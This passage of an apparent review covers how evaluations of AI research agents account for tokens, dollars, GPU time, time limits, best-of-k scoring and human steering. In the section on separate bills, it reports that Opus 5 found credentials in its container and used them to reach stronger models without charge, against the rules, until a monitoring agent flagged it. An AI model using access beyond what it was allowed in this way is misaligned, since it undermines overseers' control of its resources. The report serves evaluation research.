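At the largest budget, the reported count was 4.7 times the estimate from the visible text. Tran and Kiela call the reported counts inflated and unreliable, but also suggest that the provider may be counting reasoning it never shows. In that case, the reported count of 1,687 could be correct and the estimate from the visible text too low.

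The smallest budget is harder to explain. The visible text averaged 124 words, which can hardly fit into 90 tokens. Hidden reasoning would make the token count too large for the visible text, not too small. Perhaps the provider shows a rewritten version of the reasoning, or perhaps the two figures cover different things. In either case, a researcher outside the company can't tell which number belongs in the ledger.

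Tran and Kiela matched the reasoning-token limits they set for single models and teams, since they could not control actual use. Actual use can differ greatly under the same limit. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single model used 724 reasoning tokens on average and answered 41.7% of the MuSiQue questions correctly. A team whose members answered independently, with a judge choosing among their answers, used 3,267 and got 33.0%. Because the team did worse despite using more tokens, the imbalance doesn't threaten their conclusion that the single model did better. If the team had won, it would have been unclear whether the arrangement or the extra reasoning was responsible. Their budget also leaves out prompts and final answers, which a full ledger would include.

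Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can count the tokens themselves. For hosted models, they can at best keep the provider's usage record for each call and say where the numbers came from. Many publications give too little information for even a rough recount. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, cite an audit finding that agent evaluations often omit details of cost. Of the 24 research systems whose papers Ding and colleagues examined in full, only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Xu and colleagues compared their system with published ones on ten ALE-Bench problems and found no token totals for the published systems, only generations, hours or dollars.

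### When to use dollars or joules

Tokens work best when every search uses the same model and a similar mix of input and output. The count then stays valid when prices change. For comparing different models, or runs that combine model calls with rented machines, dollars are usually better. The cost of a run is

C = a·F + k·K + o·Q + m·H

where F, K and Q are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, H is the number of machine hours, and *a*, *k*, *o* and *m* are the prices. A paper that reports the four quantities separately lets a reader recalculate the cost with next year's prices.

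Dollar figures also have to cover the same expenses. A test in the AIDE² study allowed $5 per problem per run to cover both model calls and running the programs. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test, their $5 covered only the model calls. Running the programs took at most 0.79 processor hours per run, or about 8 cents, so the mismatch hardly matters there, but it would matter a great deal on a benchmark like FML-bench, where the GPU is the main expense.

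Measuring energy is useful when electricity is the limiting resource or when the comparison concerns environmental impact. A GPU that draws 400 watts for 45 minutes uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs less than 5 cents, while renting the GPU for that time at $2 an hour costs $1.50. Because electricity is such a small part of the rent, the cheapest run may not use the least energy, since an older GPU might be cheaper to rent but need more energy for the same training.

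Measuring energy requires access to the hardware. A laboratory can meter its own machines, but a customer cannot meter a hosted model, because the provider processes requests from many customers together. If an agent calls a hosted model and trains on a local GPU, the measured energy would cover the training but not the model calls, so it would be wrong to report it as the energy of the whole run.

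### Why a cap on tool calls is a poor cost limit

Tool calls differ even more than model calls do. One may list the files in a directory, and another may train a model for hours. If two agents are each allowed 100 calls, one that only lists directories uses almost no machine time, while one that starts a five-minute training run with every call uses more than eight GPU hours.

Some harnesses completely separate a tool call from the work it starts. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a research environment where a call that starts a training run returns immediately and the training continues in the background. The agent can start several jobs at once and cancel the unpromising ones, so the number of calls depends largely on how often the agent checks on its jobs.

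A cap on calls mostly changes how an agent works. An agent with few calls left can put ten shell commands into one script, which counts as one call instead of ten. Another agent may check the log of a long job every minute and run out of calls having used very few resources. A cap is still useful for stopping an agent that is stuck in a loop and for limiting how often it sees a score, even though calls differ in the resources they use.

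A cap also does little to equalize resource use when few runs reach it. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose five small experiments for each paper. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several instances. The proposing agents reached their tool-call limit in only 5% of cases. Their use varied freely below that limit, so only the ledger shows how much each one consumed.

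Kanke calls the models that then carried out the experiments executors. Each could make at most 60 model calls, spend up to $6 on them, and use a machine with one GPU for up to 45 minutes. The spending limit restricted the size of the calls as well as their number, and the time limit covered machine use, which the $6 did not. Most experiments stayed far below the limits, with a median implementation time of 12 minutes.

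### When the machine's clock runs

Machine time needs a rule for when counting starts and stops. In Kanke's study, the clock starts with the executor's first command on the machine, so the instructions advise writing the code beforehand. An executor that starts the machine and then thinks for ten minutes uses ten of its 45 minutes, even if the processor is idle.

Under Meng and colleagues' arrangement, the agent works in a small container without a GPU and sends jobs to shared services. It uses computing resources only while a service is running a job. The same experiment can therefore count as 20 minutes on a rented machine and 12 minutes as a service job. Both figures are correct, but comparing them directly would make the rented machine's user look wasteful.

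The ledger should also record whether machine time includes checking the result. Kanke reran every finished experiment on a fresh machine, after deleting the first run's results, to confirm that the code produced them. For agents working alone, implementing an experiment took 13.3 GPU minutes on average and the rerun another 8.3. Leaving out the rerun would omit more than a third of the GPU time.

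### Keeping separate accounts

With a single budget, an agent that reasons at length may have nothing left for experiments. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the agent two budgets. The agent has three hours to design a test of at least 100 questions that scores and ranks language models much as established benchmarks do. It can spend $100 on its own model calls and another $100 on trying out questions on other models.

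With separate accounts, an agent that needs only $20 to think can't spend the other $80 on more trials, even if that would be the best use of it. Separating the accounts makes the agents' opportunities more equal, but it takes away part of the decision about how to do the research. The choice between separate and shared accounts depends on whether the benchmark is supposed to measure that decision.

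A third account covers running the finished test on 13 models, with limits of $120 in total and $30 for any one model. The test designed by Grok 4.7 had 107 questions and cost $8.63 to run, while Claude Fable 5.1's had 110 questions and cost $109.41, including $33.97 for a model to grade the answers. Grok's questions were short, and a program could grade them. Its test also agreed more often with the established benchmarks about which of two models was stronger, in 74.9% of pairs compared with 67.8% for Claude's.

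The number of questions was no guide to the cost. Zhang and colleagues compared the cost of running GPT-5.5 on two of the tests. It completed 107 of Grok's questions for $1.59 and 115 questions from a test by Claude Fable 5 for $26.55, nearly 17 times as much. Fable 5's test reached the $120 limit after producing 20 of the 39 required scores, and the main ranking leaves it out.

Separate accounts also show where a cost comes from. In Kanke's study, the cost of proposing experiments differed about a hundredfold between the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, and the most expensive, Claude Fable 5.1. The cost of implementing and rerunning an experiment differed only about twofold, because the same two executors did this work for every model. The total cost per paper was $9.10 for Luna working alone and $25.90 for Fable working alone. Comparing only the proposing models' bills would make this roughly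 threefold difference look like a hundredfold one.

Cheap proposals can also waste money on execution, so the price of an idea is a poor guide to the price of a useful result. Kanke used other models to judge which experiments were sound, valuable and new. Working alone, Luna produced about 8 such experiments per $100 and Fable about 9. Most of Luna's proposals fell short, but each still had to go through the executor, so Luna's very low price brought no advantage. A team of Luna instances produced 25 per $100, against 6 for a team of Fable instances. Each arrangement ran only once per paper, so these ratios could change on a second attempt.

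Meng and colleagues charge an agent for each service it uses while improving a small language model by training it or changing its harness. The services train models, run them, call stronger models, evaluate candidates and rent temporary machines. Each service checks the remaining budget with a central authorization service before doing any work, and reports the cost afterwards. The system also stops a training run if the money runs out partway through, because a job that takes hours could greatly overspend if the budget were checked only at the start.

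Each agent had $500 for each of five benchmarks, or $2,500 in all. The table gives each agent's total spending and its result, which is how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score the agent closed, as an average share.

| Research agent | Spent | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 43.4% |
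| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 33.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 20.8% |

Across the six agents, those that spent more generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Meng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that spending does not explain the ranking, since Opus 5 beat Opus 5.5 with less money and DeepSeek beat Astra with less. The spending might have helped, or the stronger agents might have found more worth trying, and six agents with one run per benchmark are too few to tell. Four further runs with the budget doubled to $1,000 don't settle it either. Three scored higher than the $500 runs, two of them only slightly. In the fourth, Opus 5 spent about twice as much on a benchmark of terminal tasks and scored 6 percentage points lower.

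The amounts in the table exclude the research agent's own model calls and the final evaluation, which Meng and colleagues billed separately. An agent that reasons for many hours before each experiment can therefore look economical. The figures show how well the agents used the services, not the total cost of improving the model.

The separate bill also gave one agent a way around the budget. Early in a run, Opus 5 searched its container and found the credentials for its own model calls. It wrote scripts that tried the credentials on about 14 models and checked its balance before and after each request. The balance did not change. The credentials let it reach stronger models without spending any of its $500, although the rules allowed it only one such model, through the paid service. A second agent monitoring the run reported this, and the researchers stopped the run and excluded it from the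 results. By then Opus 5 had made 15 successful, uncharged requests worth about 6 cents.

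## Time budgets: how comparisons at several time limits are built

Token budgets don't apply to human experts, so studies that compare agents with people usually limit time instead. The best-known example is RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues, 2024). *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, designed to compare agents and human experts under time limits. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists RE-Bench's time limits as 8 to 32 hours.

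To build such a comparison, researchers put the scores from all tasks on a common scale and fix a total of *T* hours. An agent may use all *T* hours in one run or split them into *k* separate runs of *T*/*k* hours each, and only the best run counts. Repeating this for several values of *T* shows how agents and people compare at short and long time limits.

### A common scale

One task may measure seconds and another prediction error, so averaging the raw scores would make no sense. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, use a scale that they liken to RE-Bench's. If *b* is the score of the starting solution and *c* is a ceiling, a raw score *r* becomes

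s = (r − b)/(c − b)

Cole and colleagues count scores below 0 as 0 and scores above 1 as 1. Suppose a script takes 300 seconds at the start, the ceiling is 120 seconds, and an agent reduces the running time to 180 seconds. The agent's score is (180 − 300)/(120 − 300) = 0.67. Using the logarithm of the running time would give 0.56. Both are valid, but an average over tasks depends on which calculation the researchers choose and on the ceilings, some of which are exact answers and others estimates of what is attainable. They therefore warn against reading their scores as percentages of human capability.

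Garikaparthi and colleagues took five recent papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to do better than the older methods that remained. They divide the agent's score by the removed method's score, so an agent that only matches the starting point still scores above zero. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, their agent's best accuracy was 80.4% and the removed method's was 88.0%, a ratio of 0.91. The strongest older method, which the agent had from the start, reached 86.8%, so the agent would score zero on the OWE-Bench scale.

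### The expected best of several runs

An eight-hour budget allows one eight-hour run, four two-hour runs or sixteen half-hour runs. The best split varies by agent. According to Cole and colleagues, splitting the time into half-hour runs suited some of the agents tested on RE-Bench, while two-hour runs gave others their highest scores. Picking the split after seeing the results gives the agent a small advantage, as it did when Oved and colleagues picked the number of evolutionary runs for each token budget this way.

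Estimating the result for *k* runs doesn't require running many fresh groups of *k*. A researcher who has recorded *n* runs with the same limit can average the best score over every group of *k* that they contain. Sort the scores so that s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(n, k) groups. Run *i* is the best in its group when the other *k* − 1 members all come from the *i* − 1 runs below it, which happens in C(i − 1, k − 1) groups. The expected best score is therefore

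E(k) = [C(k − 1, k − 1)·sₖ + C(k, k − 1)·sₖ₊₁ + … + C(n − 1, k − 1)·sₙ] / C(n, k)

Suppose five runs scored 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and *k* is 2. Of the ten possible pairs, 1.0 is the better score in four, 0.6 in three, 0.4 in two and 0.2 in one. The expected best is (4 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2)/10 = 0.68, while the mean of the five runs is 0.44. The expected best rises to 0.82 when *k* is 3 and 0.92 when *k* is 4.

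The estimate is unbiased because any *k* of the *n* independent runs are themselves *k* independent runs. Drawing the pairs with replacement would give 0.63, but that method's estimates are too low on average because it can pair a run with itself. If runs are scored pass or fail and *c* of them pass, the formula reduces to 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), the usual estimate of the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

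An unbiased estimate can still be very uncertain. The best-of-*k* estimate gives the highest score a weight of *k*/*n*, compared with 1/*n* in the mean. If the lucky run in the example had scored 0.6 instead of 1.0, the mean would have fallen by 0.08 and the best-of-two estimate by 0.16. When *k* equals *n*, the estimate is just the highest observed score. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran their agent three times per task and reported the best of three, so each of those figures is the score of a single run.

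### Who picks the best run

The expected score of 0.68 assumes that somebody always picks the better of the two runs. An agent that can use the final scorer while it works can make that choice itself. If the final score is hidden, the agent has to choose on other evidence and may pick the worse run, so best-of-*k* may overstate what it would have achieved. Chance alone can then produce a large gain. If eight runs are equally good but their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best will score about 7 points above the mean on average.

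Cole and colleagues measured how much of the gain an agent could obtain. Agents in OWE-Bench can test their work on provided cases, but hidden cases determine the score. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers compared the hidden scores of three attempts: a random one, the one that did best on the provided cases, and the one that did best on the hidden cases. The table gives four of these tasks and the average, in points out of 100.

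| Task | Random attempt | Best on provided cases | Best on hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on chess puzzles | 25.5 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| Aircraft design | 29.1 | 50.1 | 54.4 |
| Compressing a stream of database changes | 19.4 | 20.2 | 30.7 |
| Detecting bearing faults on new machines | 33.1 | 33.1 | 43.9 |
| All 21 tasks | 25.8 | 32.2 | 38.0 |

Choosing by the provided cases kept about half the gain on average. It kept nearly all the gain for the chess puzzles, where the provided and hidden cases were alike, and none for the bearings, where every attempt scored perfectly on the provided data.

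Best-of-*k* also favors agents whose scores vary more between attempts. Kimi K3.1 averaged 13.6 points over all 26 tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 12.4, but DeepSeek had the higher best-of-eight score, 23.4 against 20.6. On these figures, Kimi is the better choice for a single attempt. The bias from choosing by score grows with the number of results to choose from, and a single run may contain hundreds of candidates.

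### One long run or two short ones

Taking the better of two half-length runs beats one full-length run if the choice raises the score by more than halving the time lowers it. If the scores of half-length runs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the better of two scores is on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, above the mean. Splitting the time therefore helps only if a full-length run scores on average less than 0.56σ more than a half-length run, assuming the better run is always chosen.

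Cole and colleagues tested such a split in a randomized experiment on five tasks, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. On average, a half-length run scored 9.7 points lower than a full-length run. Submitting whichever of two half-length runs did better on the provided cases reduced the gap by 4.0 points, to 5.7 (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). Always submitting the run with the higher final score would still have left a gap of 3.4 points.

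The long run's advantage was largest, at 13 points, on a task that involved training a model. Two of the five tasks were ties, and on those the lost time had lowered scores least. Whether to split a budget therefore depends on how quickly scores rise late in a run and how much they vary between runs, both of which depend on the task and the agent.

### Short attempts by different people

An agent can start again with an empty history, but a person remembers the first attempt. Researchers therefore have to recruit several people to get independent short attempts, which makes it hard to split the human time budget fairly.

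Suppose it takes an hour to read a task and get the code running. One person with eight hours then has seven left for research. Four people with two hours each have only one hour left, and none of them can use what the others learn. An idea that needs three hours of work will appear only in the long attempt. But the four people differ in skill and luck, and counting only the best attempt selects for both. The best of four short attempts can therefore score lower or higher than one long attempt by a typical expert.

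*PaperBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published machine-learning research. Its human participants had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning. Their scores rose slowly at first, possibly because they were still digesting the paper. OpenAI's model o1 was ahead early on, but the humans overtook it after 24 hours. A comparison at a single time limit would have missed this change in ranking, which had also appeared on RE-Bench.

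That finding is about a model from 2024. In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates the abilities of AI models, reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on its coding and optimization tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Human hours also need a definition. *PaperBench* uses the best of three people's attempts as its expert score, so a score at 24 hours can represent up to 72 hours of work and should be compared with the best of three agent runs. Its timesheets include hours when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended, such as overnight. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead gave people eight hours of active time to speed up a training script with a model's help. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those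 with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which METR counts as a 1.8-fold speed-up. Active time presumably excludes periods when the model works while its user is away, so the speed-up in calendar time could differ.

### Reading a long run early

A researcher who has records of eight-hour runs may also want results for four hours. One method is to take a checkpoint, meaning the best score each run had reached after four hours, which requires no new runs. The other is to start new runs with a four-hour limit. The two methods can give different results because agents usually plan around their time limit.

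*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested a simple harness called Malena with several time limits. The prompts were almost identical apart from the stated limit and automatic reminders of the time left. Even so, scores after the same number of hours varied considerably with the limit. An agent that expects a long run may explore first and have few results at an early checkpoint, even if it would have produced something by then under a shorter limit.

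The checkpoint score can also be too high. Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same tasks with a stated limit of either four or eight hours. With eight, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Yet 38 of the 48 aircraft design runs and 40 of the 48 storm surge runs with the eight-hour limit ended within four hours. With the four-hour limit, Opus often stopped after about an hour on aircraft design. No run reached its limit, so the stated limit changed how much work the model did. The score at the four-hour mark of a run with an eight-hour limit would therefore overstate what Opus achieves when told it has only four hours.

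GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for the same time and scored the same on aircraft design whether its stated limit was eight or sixteen hours, so a single correction for all models would be wrong. Xu and colleagues read the results for smaller token budgets from one long run. This works when the search's rules ignore the total budget, but it becomes unreliable when the agent knows the total and adjusts to it.

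Using separate runs for each time limit avoids the problem but requires more runs. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits that doubled from 1/128 of the full time up to the full time, with four attempts per task at each shorter limit. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. They were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit, so which model looked better depended on the time limit.

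*Pro² Agent* (2026) reports separate 24-hour and 48-hour results for its research agent on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions. The agent had only one run per competition at each limit, so luck could easily outweigh the effect of the extra day on a single competition. The average over all 75 is more reliable. Qin and colleagues compared agents that kept their earlier work with agents that started afresh, using limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes.

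The rule for ending a run also affects the result. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tables of data, uses limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. If an agent overruns by more than a small margin, the run counts as a timeout even if the agent has already saved a submission. A checkpoint at the same moment would credit the saved work. Time spent on final scoring doesn't count toward the limit.

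A curve of average scores over time can also mislead by falling when no run has gotten worse. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) averages the best-so-far scores of the runs that are valid at each moment, so this can happen if a run becomes valid only when it has its first score. Suppose one run has scored 0.8 after an hour and a second run gets its first score, 0.4, an hour later. The average drops from 0.8 to 0.6. Qin and colleagues prevent this by counting a run as zero until it has a result.

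### Time horizons are not time budgets

METR's time horizon is also a number of hours, but it measures the difficulty of tasks and not how long an agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert takes. To estimate it, METR times people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, it has the form

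p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half. With β = 1, an agent with a horizon of two hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person half an hour.

According to METR, an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours for a task that takes a person two hours. Working for 24 hours does not show that an agent has a 24-hour horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It uses "long task" to mean one where later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

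In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and they estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks behind these figures are mostly software tasks.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere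 from about 12 to 62. METR's averages also used only people's successful attempts, and including the failed ones raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

### What the clock leaves out

Agents can do very different amounts of work in the same number of hours, and a time limit doesn't measure the difference. At the full time limit on OWE-Bench, model use cost an average of $235 per attempt for GPT-6 Astra, $105 for Claude Fable 5.2, and $1.37 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fable used more than twice as many tokens as Astra.

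Hardware can also differ. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a research agent tested on MLE-Bench, had 24 hours and up to two GPUs per run (up to 48 GPU-hours). *Pro² Agent* had the same time but one GPU per competition (24 GPU-hours). Its comparison with published systems includes ScienceFlow. *ScienceFlow* states that it compares systems by clock time because hardware and the number of simultaneous jobs vary between them. Clock-time figures are easy to collect, but the extra GPU may explain part of any difference between the two agents.

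The speed at which a provider serves the model also affects the result. Suppose a run needs a million output tokens and three hours of experiments that can't overlap with generating them. At 50 tokens a second, generating the tokens takes 5.6 hours and the run misses an eight-hour limit. At 100 tokens a second, it finishes with more than two hours to spare. METR doesn't report how long agents take on its tasks because the time varies so much with the provider and the setup. Waiting for a shared GPU has a similar effect, since the wait counts toward the limit even though neither the model nor the experiment is running.

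An agent that can manage parallel work gets more done per hour. The two GPT models in Cole and colleagues' experiments often ran commands in the background and kept working, while at the longer limits the Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their GPT-5 agent a tool for launching several experiments at once, and the agent did worse. On a reinforcement-learning task, it started three jobs, mistook their empty logs for a sign of failure, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. In another of their runs, Claude Code noticed that a training job's log had stopped changing, but explained this away and kept checking and waiting for about eight hours.

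### Limits on time and money together

In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues limited each run of their GPT-5 agent to 12 hours and $10 of model calls. A run ends when it reaches either limit, so calling it a 12-hour run may overstate its length. On a task about matching images with text, the agent spent an average of $9.66 on the main part, leaving almost nothing for the other parts. It spent only $1.62 on the main part of the reinforcement-learning task.

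The researchers then continued the best run on each task for another 12 hours with another $10. The results did not improve. Most runs had plateaued, and the agents spent the extra time on retries. Even within the original limit, progress usually stopped after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues link this to the agent losing track of its work as its history grew.

The extension is a narrow test of the effect of more time. It covered only one run per task, the best of three, and a worse run might have improved more. The agent had also planned its work for 12 hours, and Cole and colleagues' results for Opus suggest that a 24-hour limit from the start could have had a different effect.

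Starting again looks more promising for this agent than continuing. The average run scored 0.39 of the removed method's score, but the best of three averaged 0.76. Scores varied greatly between runs, partly because some runs produced no valid result. On one task, only one run in three finished the main part. Splitting a budget across runs should help here, because more time adds little and the runs differ so much. The agent could also call the grader itself, so it had the information it needed to pick the best of three. But three runs used more time and money than one extended run, up to 36 hours and $30 instead of 24 hours and $20.

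### Agents that stop early

A time limit has little direct effect on an agent that stops long before it. On OWE-Bench, the average share of the limit used ranged from 8% for the model Inkling to 95% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 used 82 to 88% of its limit, whether that was the full time or 1/128 of it.

Kirgis and colleagues saw the same problem in open-ended research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate GPU allowance, and was asked to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of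 6.

Both agents spent less than half of the money for model calls, although they could check their remaining budgets at any time. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again. The six days already included a 24-hour extension that the researchers added when the agents submitted drafts they themselves rated below the bar for acceptance. The persona agent used the extension to test a new method for nine hours, but the method failed.

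Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, partly because the agents left so much of their budget unused. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since Opus 5.5 did better work on OWE-Bench under a longer limit that it never reached. Their stronger reason is that the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments and to the reasoning, which extra hours of the same work wouldn't correct.

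An obvious response to an agent stopping early is to make it continue. Kirgis and colleagues point to a published result for GPT-5.5 on PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models within a fixed time. According to a note beside the result, someone prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. Kirgis and colleagues automated this when they repeated one of their own studies with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agent stopped with budget left, the harness had another instance of the model review its paper, then set the agent to work again.

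This agent spent its full $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of its time limit left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. The draft had many of the same faults as the earlier ones. Because the model and harness were also new, the repeat doesn't isolate the effect of the restarts, but it does show that spending the full budget is not enough to avoid those faults.

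Continuing a run can also bring only a small gain on more clearly defined work. Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on two OWE-Bench tasks one more hour. The tasks were designing concrete buildings and arranging a program in memory. Scores rose by half a point, with a 95% interval from −1 to 2.

Whether to prompt an agent to continue when it stops early depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing an agent to run unattended overnight needs to know if it tends to stop early. A researcher studying what a model can do with 24 hours of work may reasonably prompt it to continue, but should do the same for every agent in the comparison. If a person sends the prompts, they also count as human help, and researchers should record their number and wording.

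## Human help: counting what people contribute to a run

A count of interventions gives every message the same weight, but a prompt to continue is about the least help a person can give an agent, while other messages change what the agent is studying. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of nearly 14 hours in which an agent wrote a short machine-learning paper with only four "human steering events".

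One of the four messages was the research brief. In another, sent after the agent had completed a study on synthetic data, a person told it to look for a more significant question and allowed it to install software for reading real observations. All the paper's results on sea surface temperatures come from the six hours after that message. The other two messages told the agent that references didn't count toward the page limit and asked for figures and missing related work. The total leaves out later help. People had another model reformat the paper and check its citations, and they directed a further check of its claims against the code.

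Approvals distort the count in the opposite direction, by inflating it. If an agent asks for permission a hundred times and the person always says yes, the log records a hundred interventions, though the person may have contributed nothing but consent. One sentence that points the search in a better direction can help more than all hundred approvals.

### What to log

A useful log records four things about each intervention: the time the person spent, the exact words, the kind of help, and what followed.

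The time recorded for human help should include reading and thinking, which usually take longer than typing. If the agent had to wait for an answer, the log should also include the length of the wait. It should quote people's exact words, because "try something new" and "try this method with these settings" could both be summarized as research advice. Anything that came with the words, such as data, code or access to a new tool, needs its own entry. So do changes that people make without messaging the agent, such as an update to the harness.

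Four categories are enough to record the kind of help: approvals, corrections, research directions and changes to the harness. The last item in each entry is the agent's next change, with the scores before and after it. The person who helps should write the entry at the time, because after a success it is easy to remember the advice that seemed to cause it and forget the advice that led nowhere.

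### A month of steering

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) kept an unusually full log in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*. Their agents spent 34 days on the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest to predict how human cells respond when scientists suppress particular genes. The official grader, which used hidden data, scored at most two submissions a day, so the agents tested most candidates on a local scorer that imitated it.

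One researcher steered the work by typing messages to an assistant running on Claude Opus 5. The assistant could start, stop and adjust a separate system of parallel research agents. The system's developers also updated it during the campaign. The agents ran 4,550 local experiments and used 47 official evaluations. Their official score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342, on a scale where 1 means a prediction as good as a repeat of the real experiment. The final entry ranked 123rd of 1,458 teams. On a held-out test with new cell types, it scored 0.2199 and ranked 102nd of 807.

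The researcher typed 302 messages. Wang and colleagues classified 124 of them as administration or reporting and the other 178 as steering. The steering messages contained 2,997 words in total, with a median of 10 words per message.

| Kind of steering message | Messages | Words | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status check | 34 | 193 | 6 |
| Go-ahead | 21 | 77 | 4 |
| Submission decision | 32 | 568 | 18 |
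| Correction or rule | 20 | 326 | 16 |
| Research direction | 29 | 1,165 | 40 |
| Harness change | 42 | 668 | 16 |

Status checks and go-aheads make up almost a third of the messages but only 9% of the words, while research directions make up a sixth of the messages and 39% of the words. Counting words therefore gives a better idea of how much the researcher contributed than counting messages does, though the most valuable message was short.

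### The metric stuck at zero

The official score is the average of six metrics. One of them, mse, measures the error in the predicted size of each cell response, and the grader sets the metric's score to zero whenever the error exceeds a threshold. Every early entry exceeded it. A change that reduced the error but left it above the threshold still scored zero on mse, so the search had no way to distinguish better predictions of size from worse ones.

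On Day 5 the researcher pointed out that mse was always zero and asked the system to lower the error. The system then gave the agents the raw error, without the threshold, as a separate objective. On Day 8 a test entry earned the first credit on mse, though its total score was below the best so far. On Day 9 an entry with a new model of response size raised the official score from 0.1339 to 0.1787, the largest gain of the campaign. By then the researcher had made the remark four times in three days.

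The remark accounts for only part of the 0.0448 gain. The mse metric rose from 0 to 0.113, and as one of six metrics it added 0.0188 to the average, or 42% of the gain. A metric of how well the predictions for different genes can be told apart added slightly more, 0.0193. The Day 9 entry also had a new model for the direction of each response, which followed a separate Day 6 message suggesting methods that use the GPU. Still, the remark continued to help, and by the end mse accounted for about 39% of the total improvement over the best Day 1 entry.

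Wang and colleagues list the ten interventions they consider most important, with the change in official score that followed each one. The table shows five of them.

| Day | Message, paraphrased | What followed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One metric is always zero, so lower the error | Raw error became an objective | +0.0448 |
| 12 | No gain in two days, so research more widely | The system read papers and the grader's code | +0.0191 |
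| 21 | Use both daily submissions | Official results rose from one to two a day | none given |
| 26 | The agents may add new datasets | They added six | +0.0082 |
| 28 | Try a particular published method | It passed local tests, then lost officially | −0.0054 |

The last column shows what followed each message, but the message may not have caused all of it. For example, the 0.0082 listed for the new datasets is the entire gain from Day 28, and Wang and colleagues attribute only about 60% of that gain to the data.

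Approvals could also slow the work. In the week after the Day 9 success, the system received only one official result, partly because every submission needed the researcher's consent. A plain count of interventions would be low for that week and would not include the delay.

### Rules that lasted and advice that didn't

The system kept following six operational rules, such as never resubmitting an old entry to restore a rank, after the researcher stated them once. But the researcher had to repeat advice about how to spend effort. The researcher asked the system 14 times to use idle GPUs, including four times after the assistant had built a job queue for that purpose, and told it in about 13 messages to keep exploring after a local success.

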